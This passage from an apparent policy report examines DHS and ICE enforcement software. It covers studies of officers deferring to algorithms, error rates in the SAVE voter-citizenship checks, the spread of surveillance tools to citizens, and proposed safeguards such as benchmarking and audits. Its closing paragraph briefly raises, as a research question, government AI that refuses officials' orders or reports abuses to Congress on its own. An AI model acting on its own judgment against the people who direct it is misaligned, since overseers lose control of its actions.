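DHS often justifies its exemptions by pointing out that an officer reviews the output. Just Security found this reasoning in the 2024 inventory, and Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls it a fallacy. OMB's memorandum partly supports Froude, because under it a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Experiments and field studies can help show how much protection the officer provides.

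In some recent experiments, people readily followed biased AI advice. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research center asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored candidates of one race, they did too, up to 90 percent of the time.

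Older research on face recognition is closer to what ICE officers do. White and colleagues, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), tested people on a system that checks passport applications for fraud. The software showed the closest matches from a large database, and the person decided whether any of them was the applicant. Participants were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. So training can help, but experience alone may not. GAO recommended in 2023 that ICE monitor whether staff who use face recognition in criminal investigations had completed their training, according to Biometric Update.

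*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert when other evidence contradicted the advice. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice from either source if it fitted a stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them alert to it.

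In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock policing system. The officers tended to follow the recommendations that matched their own judgment, and explaining the system's reasoning did not affect their trust in it. ICE's detention officers behaved similarly before 2017, rejecting most recommendations to release people but almost none to detain them. If this pattern is common, human review will catch errors mainly when officers already disagree with the recommendation.

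Overriding algorithms more often would not necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In a randomized trial covering 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that seeing a risk assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. But the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge, so the trial does not support removing the human.

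The best results for human review come from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where a technical fault made the county's software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that staff also reduced racial disparity. The gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children was 9 percent, but would have been 20 percent if the algorithm had decided alone. Staff had heard the callers and could look up the family's history, so they could compare the score with other information.

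### How much an override rate can reveal

Researchers can't run a controlled trial on most enforcement tools, but a figure that agencies often record sets a limit on what their reviewers achieve. Let o be the share of recommendations that reviewers override and e the share that are wrong. Even if every override corrects an error, the share of errors that reviewers catch cannot exceed

o / e

Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, as Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). If the software misclassified 5 percent of people, the clerks corrected at most 12 percent of its errors.

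ICE overrode about 3.5 percent of its software's detention recommendations in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. If 10 percent were wrong, officers corrected at most 35 percent of the errors. The true error rate is unknown and partly a matter of judgment, but it could be higher than 10 percent. Judges granted bond in 40 percent of New York bond hearings. If the software was wrong that often, ICE's overrides corrected less than a tenth of its errors. That rate is probably too high for all detainees, because people who get a hearing may have stronger cases.

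None of the experiments reproduces an arrest or a fraud check, and they differ from real enforcement in ways that could change the results.

| Study | Resembles enforcement because | Differs because |
|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Staff compare a face with a list of likely matches | Passport photographs are clear, and nobody is waiting on the street |
| Selten and colleagues | The participants are police officers | The recommendations have no real consequences |
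| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Civil servants weigh a prediction against other evidence | The case is invented, and a scandal had put participants on guard |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | The decisions affect people's liberty | A judge is independent and hears from both sides |
| Allegheny County | Staff choose which cases to investigate | They have their own information about the family |
| Poland | Clerks process many cases with little time | The result affects services, not penalties |

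Most of these differences suggest that review would work less well in immigration enforcement. Unlike a volunteer in an experiment, an officer with a target of eight arrests a day has a reason to accept a match. The Oregon testimony is a small piece of evidence to the contrary, because the officer there doubted the app's first match and searched again, although officers still arrested the woman.

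Fraud checks are better suited to human review, because a caseworker can telephone an employer before stopping a payment. Michigan's investigators could do this, but the state still reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings they had worked on. An ICE officer can compare an address from ELITE with other records, but often has to visit to be sure who lives there.

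## Evidence on whether the tools spread to citizens

The person living at an address on ELITE's map may be a US citizen. Immigration tools that affected citizens only by mistake could still do great harm, but a president could not easily use them against voters, journalists or opponents in general. The broader worry about concentrated power therefore depends on the tools spreading to citizens. Most benefit claimants are citizens, so for benefits software the equivalent question is whether it spreads to people who don't claim benefits.

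Mackler argues that surveillance systems built for noncitizens rarely stay confined to them. Three different things can look like evidence for this.

- Accident. An agency looking for noncitizens stops a citizen or collects a citizen's data along the way.
- Extension. The same agency deliberately uses the tool on new people.
- Adoption. Another agency takes over the tool, or its data, for a new purpose.

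Every kind of enforcement affects some bystanders, so accidental effects are weak evidence of growing power. They matter more if the agency keeps the bystanders' data, because it can use the data deliberately later.

### Watchlists after 2001

Mackler's main precedent is the surveillance that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. The history of the terrorist watchlist partly fits. In 1987 the State Department started a list called TIPOFF to stop suspected terrorists from getting visas, so the watchlist began with foreigners abroad, whom courts protect least. By September 2001 TIPOFF had about 60,000 names, while the list of people airlines had to keep off planes had fewer than 20. Officials had added two future hijackers to TIPOFF that August, but nobody checked domestic passengers against it.

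In September 2003 President Bush ordered agencies to combine their terrorist watchlists. The FBI now runs the combined list and shares it with local police, who may see a notice when they check a driver's name. In 2004 Congress told the Transportation Security Administration to check airline passengers against it, including citizens on domestic flights. A presidential directive and a statute thus extended screening once used for visas to everyone who flies.

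Few Americans are on the watchlist, however. In 2017 it contained about 1.2 million people, of whom about 4,600, or less than half a percent, were citizens or permanent residents, according to figures the government gave in a lawsuit. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon held that Americans on the no-fly list had no fair way to challenge their placement, and the government began telling citizens and permanent residents, but not other foreigners, whether they were on it. A broader challenge to the watchlist failed on appeal in 2021.

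CBP's main border database, TECS, includes the FBI's watchlist data. Officials have used TECS to retaliate against migrants' rights activists, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. In 2018 and 2019, CBP placed alerts on Americans associated with a migrant caravan, including journalists and lawyers, so that officers would question them at the border. Extending the use of TECS in this way required no new technology or law.

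### SAVE and the voter rolls

The best-documented case of adoption is SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a USCIS system that originally checked whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. It matches records and does not need machine learning, so it is evidence about linked data more than about AI. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), a request to the Supreme Court, sets out most of SAVE's legal history.

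| Year | Change | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The government must build a system for states to verify immigration status | Statute |
| 1996 | The immigration service must answer other agencies' questions about citizenship for any lawful purpose | Statute |
| 2005 | States begin checking voters | Agreements with DHS |
| 2025 | SAVE adds Social Security records, citizens born in the country and bulk searches | Executive order, then an agreement between two agencies |

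Some of the demand for the 2025 expansion came from states. Florida and Texas had sued in October 2024, under President Biden, because the old system could not process most of their queries. It required an immigration number, which election officials often lack and people born in the United States don't have.

A state can now upload a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers to SAVE, which compares it with Social Security records. If these do not confirm that someone is a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 other systems, and then an analyst reviews the case. If citizenship is still unconfirmed, SAVE tells the state to ask the voter for proof. In Texas, voters had 30 days to reply before they could lose their registration.

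The main weakness is that immigrants who become citizens don't have to tell the Social Security Administration, so its records may still list them as foreigners. DHS knew about this. Its internal analysis in 2025 warned of "incomplete or false results", according to the court opinion attached to the Department of Justice's application.

By September 2026, SAVE had confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,270. Texas has published the most detail on how many flags were wrong. The statewide figures come from a press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026), and the county figures come from The Texas Tribune and The Washington Times (2026).

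| Place | People flagged | Confirmed as citizens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | 578 | 21% |
| Denton County | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Travis County | 97 | 65 | 67% |

The counties' shares differ partly because officials checked citizenship in different ways. Denton County counted voters who sent in proof of citizenship. Travis County counted people whose citizenship the state's driver's license agency had already verified, though an earlier investigation there had put the share at 25 percent. All three figures are minimums because they would leave out any citizen who missed the letter.

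The Texas results are also the best evidence that SAVE can improve. Officials cleared 506 of the 578 citizens because SAVE had added passport records after the first search. If SAVE had included those records from the start, there would have been 72 known errors among 2,218 flags, or about 3 percent. But passport records don't help naturalized citizens who have never had a passport.

A December 2026 study found that 22 percent of the people SAVE flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). If that share held for all 28,635 people flagged, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300, or one in 10,000 of those it checked. Errors make up a large share of these flags, as they do of fraud flags, because real cases are rare. Friedman and Orey's *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (2026) reports that Utah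 officials audited more than 2 million voter records and found 27 noncitizens and 25 more people who were probably noncitizens.

*Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes a report that still finds SAVE valuable as a first screen. The alternative can be worse. In 2019, before the overhaul, Texas announced 95,000 potential noncitizens on its voter rolls, but many turned out to be naturalized citizens with outdated records, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). That was about 35 times as many people as SAVE flagged in the state in 2025. As with MiDAS, the harm depends largely on whether officials investigate a flag themselves or make the person disprove it.

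The flags have also been used politically. During a speech by President Trump on election security in July 2026, DHS released a report claiming that Georgia had about 2,500 noncitizen voters. Groves reports in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (2026) that most of them had applied to register but were never on the rolls.

### The lawsuit over SAVE

The League of Women Voters and other groups sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to block the system that November because the groups had not shown irreparable harm. By the next summer, they had sworn statements from naturalized citizens whom Texas had told to prove their citizenship. The state had canceled some of these citizens' voter registrations. On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan set aside the system's expansion, ruling that it violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative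 Procedure Act.

The government argued that SAVE does not disqualify anyone, because it only reports whether federal records confirm a person's citizenship, and the state decides what to do. Sooknanan rejected this, partly because DHS's standard agreement requires states to demand proof from any voter whose citizenship SAVE cannot confirm. If courts eventually accept the government's argument, it would be hard to challenge the federal officials who run the database or the data they provide, even though state officials act on that data.

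An appeals court voted 2–1 to leave the ruling in force, but on September 25 the Supreme Court suspended it while the case continues. The majority reasoned that the ruling stopped the government from helping states with individual checks before the midterm elections, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to lawful voters.

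Mackler writes that a targeting model built for immigration needs only different data to reach citizens. With SAVE, the judge found access to the data unlawful, so the need for different data did pose a legal obstacle. But she ruled 13 months after SAVE's expansion began, longer than judges took to act in any of the immigration data cases, even though citizens were among the victims and voting rights were at stake.

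Five weeks before the 2026 vote, the search for noncitizen voters had not led to voter-roll purges large enough to affect the election, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the last 90 days before a federal election, though courts disagree about whether this protects noncitizens who were never eligible.

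Federal agencies' requests to SAVE outnumber voter checks. The agencies have submitted more than 298 million, mostly with the new search features, as the administration tries to keep ineligible immigrants from receiving benefits. States must also use the expanded system before issuing commercial driver's licenses, and NPR reports that the administration is using it to compile lists of adult citizens in each state. Such lists would be new in American government, and officials could use them for much more than elections.

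### Drivers far from the border

Border Patrol, the part of CBP that polices the areas between official crossings, records license plates with roadside cameras. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route, according to PBS News' *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025). The program began about a decade ago to fight smuggling and has grown over the past five years, according to the Associated Press' *Border Patrol is monitoring US drivers*. It now covers traffic between cities as far inland as Chicago and San Antonio.

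No new statute allowed this. Border Patrol officers away from the border need reasonable suspicion to stop a car, but they can pass an algorithm's flag to local police. The Supreme Court held in Whren v. United States (1996) that police may stop a driver for any traffic violation, whatever their real reason. Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, objects that officers use traffic violations as a pretext to act on the algorithm's flags. The driver and the judge may then hear only about the violation, not the flag.

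The license plate program expanded, but mainly to new places. It covered Americans from the start, because a license plate does not show the driver's citizenship and many smugglers are citizens. The program is therefore a poor example of an agency trying a tool on noncitizens and later using it on everyone else.

Private companies and local police programs that receive federal grants have helped to enlarge Border Patrol's database, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025).

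### Citizens' and protesters' faces

Most documented Mobile Fortify scans of citizens look like accidents that DHS expected. Jay Stanley of the ACLU quotes a department document acknowledging that officers may photograph citizens. In their lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago say agents detained Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago resident who had told them he was a citizen but had no identification with him. The agents allegedly handcuffed him, put him in an unmarked car and scanned his face before letting him go, according to Biometric Update.

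DHS could argue that the app helped Gutierrez by confirming what he had said. Illinois and Chicago argue that federal law allows the department to collect biometric data inside the country only after it has begun removal proceedings, so officers may not scan people to find out whether there is a reason to detain them. If judges agree, DHS will have to change the practice for noncitizens too.

The consequence claim depends more on what happens to the photograph afterwards. In 2023 a CBP official at John F. Kennedy airport said that the agency kept citizens' images for no more than 12 hours, according to Mother Jones (2026). The limit for Mobile Fortify photographs is 15 years. Just Futures Law says that DHS also stores the location of each photograph. An accidental scan at a demonstration could therefore leave a lasting record that the person was there.

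The evidence that officers deliberately scan protesters to build such records is weaker. Just Futures Law cites reports that agents told protesters they would add their faces to a database, and that some people lost access to faster airport screening soon after a scan. Plaintiffs in another lawsuit say they must give up their rights or let the government brand them "domestic terrorists", according to Law&Crime. These are allegations, and people can lose access to faster screening for other reasons. If the plaintiffs prove them, this would be one of the clearest examples of extension, because the agency would be scanning its political opponents.

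CBP has also offered local police an app called Mobile Identify, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project says is for officers who enforce immigration law under agreements with ICE. If they use it only for that work, another agency is using the tool for the same purpose. But the same officers also investigate burglaries and manage demonstrations, so limiting the app to immigration enforcement would depend on their following the rules.

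### Where the tools came from

Many of these tools existed before immigration agencies used them. British police developed license plate readers in the 1970s. The US military paid for much of the early research on face recognition. Police in Tampa, Florida, used it to scan the crowd at the Super Bowl in January 2001, and Baltimore police used it on protesters in 2015, ten years before ICE had Mobile Fortify.

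Both tools and data have moved into immigration enforcement from other parts of government. Palantir had early backing from the CIA's venture capital fund and worked for intelligence agencies and the army before ICE hired it to run its case management system in 2014. ICE's detention software resembles the risk scores that criminal courts had long used to set bail. Under a program that began in 2008, DHS automatically receives the fingerprints that local police take from anyone they arrest, and ICE more recently obtained Medicaid and tax records.

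| Tool or data | Earlier home | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist watchlist | Visa screening | Air travel and policing |
| SAVE | Immigrants' benefit claims | Voter rolls and driver's licenses |
| License plate readers | Policing | Border Patrol, including inland |
| Face recognition | Military research and policing | Border checks, then ICE patrols |
| Palantir's platforms | Intelligence and military work | ICE |
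| Detention risk scores | Criminal bail | ICE |
| Arrest fingerprints | Policing | Immigration enforcement |
| Medicaid records | Health insurance | Immigration enforcement |

Of the eight tools, only the watchlist and SAVE clearly began in the low-review functions and moved outward, while the other six began elsewhere. Immigration and border enforcement therefore looks like one of several places where the tools are used, and sometimes the place where an agency greatly expands what a tool can do. Face recognition and plate readers already existed, but ICE let officers on the street search an enormous collection of images by face, and Border Patrol used plate readers to judge whether journeys looked suspicious.

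This undermines the idea that these tools are first developed in immigration enforcement. It does less to weaken the worry about executive power, because a president gains from a tool's reach wherever it was invented. The table is also weaker evidence against the idea that tools develop where judges rarely review their use, because police and intelligence work can escape close review too, especially when officers are choosing whom to watch.

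### Tools that stayed put or disappeared

Some immigration tools have never spread to citizens, as far as anyone has documented. ICE still uses its detention software only for immigration detention, and no other agency adopted Hurricane Score before ICE retired it. DHS has taken fingerprints from most foreign visitors since 2004 but doesn't routinely take them from returning citizens.

The government dropped or cut back other programs. In 2002 it began requiring men from 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities, to register with immigration officials. DHS stopped using that system in 2011 and abolished it in 2016. The Pentagon's Total Information Awareness project, which aimed to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism, lost its funding in 2003 after an outcry in Congress, though intelligence agencies continued some of the work. In 2022 the IRS dropped a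 plan to require face scans for online tax accounts within weeks of objections from both parties. Politicians may have acted before any court had to because so many taxpayers can vote.

The tools that spread seem to be the general-purpose ones. A license plate reader works on any car and a face search works on any face, but a tool that makes recommendations about immigration detention is of little use to anyone who doesn't run it. If this pattern holds, a tool's versatility may predict its spread better than the strength of judicial review where it was first used does.

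### Why these histories cannot give a rate

Historians and journalists write about SAVE and license plate readers because these tools spread, and they rarely write about databases that stayed in one office. A collection of well-known cases will therefore make spread look more common than it is.

Let s be the share of tools that spread, a the chance that someone documents a tool that spread, and b the chance that someone documents one that did not. The share of documented tools that spread is

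sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose that 10 out of 100 tools spread, and that researchers document 90 percent of those 10 but only 5 percent of the other 90. Tools that spread would then account for 9 / (9 + 4.5), or about 67 percent, of the published histories, although only 10 percent of all tools spread.

To estimate reliably how often the tools spread, researchers would need to list every tool that immigration agencies used in a given year, including little-known ones, and follow each for a decade or more. They would need a similar list from functions with stronger review, such as income tax, for comparison, because tools may spread just as often from those functions. The federal inventory is a possible starting point, despite its gaps, but researchers would also have to check whether state and local agencies had adopted the tools.

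## Proposed checks, weighed against the evidence

CBP completed the federal safeguards for its traveler identity app, then made them optional by removing the app's high-impact label. It didn't need the agreement of any court, legislature or traveler to do so. Reformers have proposed many other checks on enforcement software. A useful check would have caught a failure that has already happened, and would be hard for the agency to drop when it becomes inconvenient.

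### Telling people that software flagged them

Mackler proposes notifying people when AI contributes to an enforcement or immigration decision about them and letting them challenge the result. In an asylum case, the officer could show the applicant the passages that resemble other applications and ask for an explanation. That would have helped the clients in the Florida fraud scheme, who did not know what the sham business had filed in their names. USCIS could make this change itself, or Congress could require it.

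Notice can also help people who cheat. A preparer who files 100 reworded copies of a story and sees 60 clients questioned learns which 40 rewordings worked. Engstrom and Ho describe a similar risk in finance, where companies might bury a damaging disclosure in boilerplate to get it past the software that reads their filings. The danger depends on what the agency reveals. Publishing the similarity threshold would let every preparer know how much to change. Questioning one applicant about one passage, after the statement is on file, reveals much less.

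ICE could not give people notice before an arrest, because they might move. It could name the software and its output in the arrest record, so that lawyers would not have to learn about a face search through a court hearing, as happened in Oregon. But if officers visited a family's home by mistake, there would be no arrest record. Notice also has to reach people, and Michigan posted its fraud questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer used.

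### Privacy assessments before deployment

Mackler would suspend any system without a completed, published privacy impact assessment, and argues that this only requires agencies to follow the 2002 statute. The rule would have delayed the nationwide expansion of asylum text matching, but probably not prevented it. An assessment explains how a system uses personal data, but does not have to measure how often the system is wrong. Officers continued to scan people with Mobile Fortify after ICE's internal privacy analysis recorded that people could not refuse a scan.

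The existing law is also weaker than the proposal implies. It requires agencies to publish assessments only "if practicable" and lets them withhold sensitive material. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the privacy group EPIC could not sue over an inadequate assessment for a census question on citizenship, because it had not shown that its members were harmed. After that ruling, there may be nobody who can stop an agency that skips the assessment.

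Congress could solve this by forbidding agencies to spend money on a system until its assessment is public. Officials who violate such a ban risk penalties, so they would have a personal reason to comply. But the ban would also cause delays. If privacy assessments took as long as the FBI's backlogged AI reviews, which averaged 170 days in 2024, a useful tool could go unused for almost half a year.

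### Outside audits

DHS decides which of its systems are too sensitive to list publicly, and Mackler wants independent auditors to check such decisions. An auditor with access to ICE's internal records could have asked why they included nearly twice as many tools as the public list, and why DHS exempted ELITE from the high-impact rules.

Giving an auditor both independence and power is difficult. After Trump v. Slaughter, Congress probably can no longer restrict the president's power to fire members of commissions that wield executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new board that could order ICE to stop using a tool would therefore probably answer to the president. GAO is more independent of the president because only Congress can remove its head. But the Supreme Court held in Bowsher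 v. Synar (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove cannot execute the laws, so GAO can publish its findings but cannot order an agency to stop using a tool.

Congress could instead set the consequence by statute, requiring agencies to retire any targeting tool that has gone two years without a published GAO audit. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A president might object that the requirement gives GAO a veto, and the courts have not settled how far such a requirement could go.

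Engstrom and Ho consider a board inside the agency, with members from universities, affected groups and other agencies. It could review a tool before and after deployment and check whether it affects groups unequally, without the delay of formal rulemaking. They worry that the board would take up the time of scarce technical staff and still not see how the tool works day to day. At DHS, the board might also be short-lived, since the department sent layoff notices to its civil rights staff in 2025.

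### Public comment on software design

ICE removed the "release" recommendation from its detention software without consulting anyone outside the agency. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that some design choices like this should go through public notice and comment. He would require it only when three conditions are met: officials have to use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests; its design limits the reasoning that the law allows them; and that design shapes the official record that courts review.

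His other example is eCAT, which Social Security's disability examiners must use for initial decisions. It takes them through a series of screens and produces the written explanation that judges later read. The agency once changed eCAT, without amending the regulation, to stop examiners from basing a decision on a particular rule. The change was meant to keep examiners from misusing the rule, so it may have been correct. But if software removes a legitimate line of reasoning, a judge who reads the explanation can't tell that anything is missing.

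The ICE example may not meet the third condition. An immigration judge reconsiders detention from scratch, and federal law bars courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgment in individual cases, so it is doubtful that the software shapes a record for judicial review. Talbert treats this condition as the main limit on his test. If applied strictly, it could exclude the edit that cut releases by about half. The test would also miss ELITE, because officers use it before there is any case file.

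Courts could adopt a broader version under the existing APA, as Shah urges for secret enforcement policies generally. Agencies would reply that the APA exempts rules about internal procedure. Talbert excludes minor changes that do not materially affect outcomes, but an agency may not know a change's effect until after making it. Engstrom and Ho add that comments on a proposed system cannot show how it will perform in use, especially if it keeps learning.

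### Deciding a random share of cases without the software

Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking to measure that performance. An agency that adopts a tool would have staff decide a random set of cases without it, then compare the results with those of cases in which staff used it. Social Security, for example, could randomly select disability cases in which to switch off the software that checks draft decisions.

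Random assignment matters because other comparisons can mislead. Social Security compared offices that volunteered to group similar cases together with offices that refused, so any improvement might have come from keener managers. Michigan's figures have the same weakness, because the cases investigators worked on may already have differed from those MiDAS decided alone. Before accusing tens of thousands of people, Michigan could have learned what the investigators contributed by assigning cases at random in the first months.

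Suppose that an unemployment agency assigns 1,000 cases to staff who use a fraud tool and 1,000 to staff who don't. Experienced reviewers, who do not know which cases involved the tool, then check every decision. They find errors in 12 percent of the cases decided with the tool and 8 percent of the others. The difference is 4 percentage points. A standard 95 percent interval for it is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

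where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. Here that gives

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/1,000) = 0.04 ± 0.026

or roughly 1.4 to 6.6 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the tool is probably making decisions worse. Across 62,784 cases, the number of fraud findings that Michigan reviewed, 4 points would mean about 2,500 additional errors.

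The precision depends on the number of cases, as the table shows for the same two error rates.

| Cases in each group | 95 percent interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | −4.3 to 12.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 to 6.6 points |
| 4,000 | 2.7 to 5.3 points |

A tool can pass a test of 1,000 cases and still harm a minority that the test was too small to examine. If only 100 people in each group speak English as a second language, a 4-point difference among them could easily be chance. To find out, the agency would have to deliberately include more of their cases.

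Benchmarking can also reveal whether staff who are supposed to check the software actually do, which would give Mackler's demand for meaningful human review a measurable standard. Repeated tests can detect a model that is becoming less accurate as claimants or fraudsters change their behavior. They also let the agency hold a contractor to a level of performance even if the contractor keeps its code secret, and they keep some staff in practice at deciding cases unaided.

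The comparison can go wrong if the people doing it are not typical. Staff who have worked with a tool may look only for the kinds of error it flags. Those who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard to beat it, and enthusiasts may imitate it. Engstrom and Ho suggest including people with long experience from before the tool arrived. If the tool is good, the people whose cases go to the comparison group also miss its benefits, although nobody can be sure it is good without a test.

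Congress could require benchmarking, or tell courts to defer more to agencies that do it. A president could order it, and a court could treat a decision based on an untested tool as arbitrary, if someone could bring the case. Engstrom and Ho do not expect many agencies to volunteer, because officials gain more from announcing a success than from discovering a failure. Food assistance would be a practical place to start. States already review a random sample of cases to calculate their payment error rates, so they have staff who know how to check decisions.

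### Why benchmarking works less well for arrests

In a benefits case, reviewers can usually establish what someone earned or paid in rent. Whether ICE should have arrested one person before another depends on priorities as well as facts, so there may be no correct answer to compare with. ICE also sees who is living at the addresses its teams visit but learns little about the people it does not choose. To find out what the software missed, it would have to send officers to a random selection of low-ranked homes, which would frighten or endanger people it had little reason to visit.

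Detention software can be only partly tested. ICE could hide the software's recommendation from officers in a random share of cases, much as researchers did with judges in Dane County. But it would observe only whether the people it released absconded or committed crimes, not what the detainees would have done if released.

Some parts of arrest software are easier to test. ICE could measure how often people live at the addresses ELITE suggests, and could try Mobile Fortify on volunteers whose identities the agency already knows. Good results would show that the tools are accurate, but not that officers use them lawfully, because officers could also use accurate software to identify protesters.

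### A right to damages

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether people should be able to claim money when the federal government violates their rights using AI. Alain Vizcay Osorio can sue the local detective who relied on a face match, but he would have had almost no chance against an ICE officer who did the same. A right to claim money from the federal government would fill that gap.

Damages tend to come too late to stop a program. Michigan agreed to its $20 million settlement in October 2022, seven years after the agency switched off the automatic fraud findings. Damages could still deter the next program if agencies expected to pay for the harm they cause, but few victims bring claims. Only about 7 percent of Michigan's fraud findings led to an appeal. If the same share of victims sued and won, an agency that did $1,000 of harm to each victim would expect to pay $70 per victim. Each award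 would have to be about 14 times the harm to make up for the victims who never sue, which is one argument for punitive damages. Cheaper legal help could raise the number of claims, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI might provide it.

Even large awards may not change an agency's behavior, because the Treasury pays most judgments against the federal government from a general fund. A person whom officers scan and release may also have trouble suing, because the Supreme Court held in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) that people must show concrete harm even if Congress has given them a right to sue.

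A pending bill would test that limit. Three Democratic senators and Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced it on February 5, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* would bar ICE, CBP and local police who enforce immigration law from using face recognition in the United States, and would give them 30 days to delete the data they hold. Anyone harmed by a violation could seek actual and punitive damages, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of residents. The government could not use improperly obtained matches as evidence, even in deportation hearings, where courts usually admit evidence from unlawful arrests.

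The ban appears to cover airports too, where face recognition has performed best. A narrower House bill would confine mobile apps such as Mobile Fortify to ports of entry. It would also require DHS to delete photographs of citizens and would effectively end the version for local police, according to 404 Media's *New Legislation Would Rein In ICE's Facial Recognition App*. To delete only citizens' photographs, DHS would first have to work out which photographs show citizens.

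Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition* predicts that the House bill will not leave committee. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control the House and could pass new versions there, but President Trump could veto them.

### Limits set by states and cities

States and cities control some of the data that enforcement software uses. A city can use its contract with a license plate camera supplier to forbid sharing records with federal agencies, and ICE cannot waive that contract. The city can also delete the records after a few days. Either step would close part of the "leaky sanctuary", in which federal officers get data from a city's own cameras.

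These limits have gaps. A state cannot tell ICE which software to use, and it could not have kept its Medicaid records from CMS, which helps pay for the program. ICE can also buy similar data from brokers. Deleting records quickly makes ordinary policing harder too, because detectives may need to know weeks later which cars passed the scene of a murder.

The federal government is trying to restrict state AI laws. President Trump's December 11, 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. It also directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws and to consider similar conditions on other grants.

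The order asks White House advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state AI laws but exempt rules on how state governments buy and use AI. That exemption would protect many limits on local police software, but it applies only to the proposed law. The order does not repeat it for the lawsuits or the grant conditions, so a state could risk losing federal money for restricting its own police's use of AI, even if it has the right to do so.

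Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws. Colorado had already replaced its act in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and the company xAI. The new version relies mainly on notice and, according to EPIC, drops many of the testing requirements.

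By June, other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Congress has considered narrower limits on state AI laws over time. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a bipartisan draft in June would have overridden those laws for three years. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would stop states from adding certain safety duties for the companies that develop the most powerful AI. States could still regulate organizations that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In November, Trahan proposed narrowing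 the limits further by letting stronger state safety laws stand.

As drafted, the bill would leave in place most state and city limits on enforcement software. It would also require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, which no federal law requires for ICE's targeting tools.

### Software that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues ask, among other research questions, whether government AI could obey court orders automatically, report abuses to Congress, or contain legal limits that officials cannot easily override. Congress might require the government to buy only software with such features.

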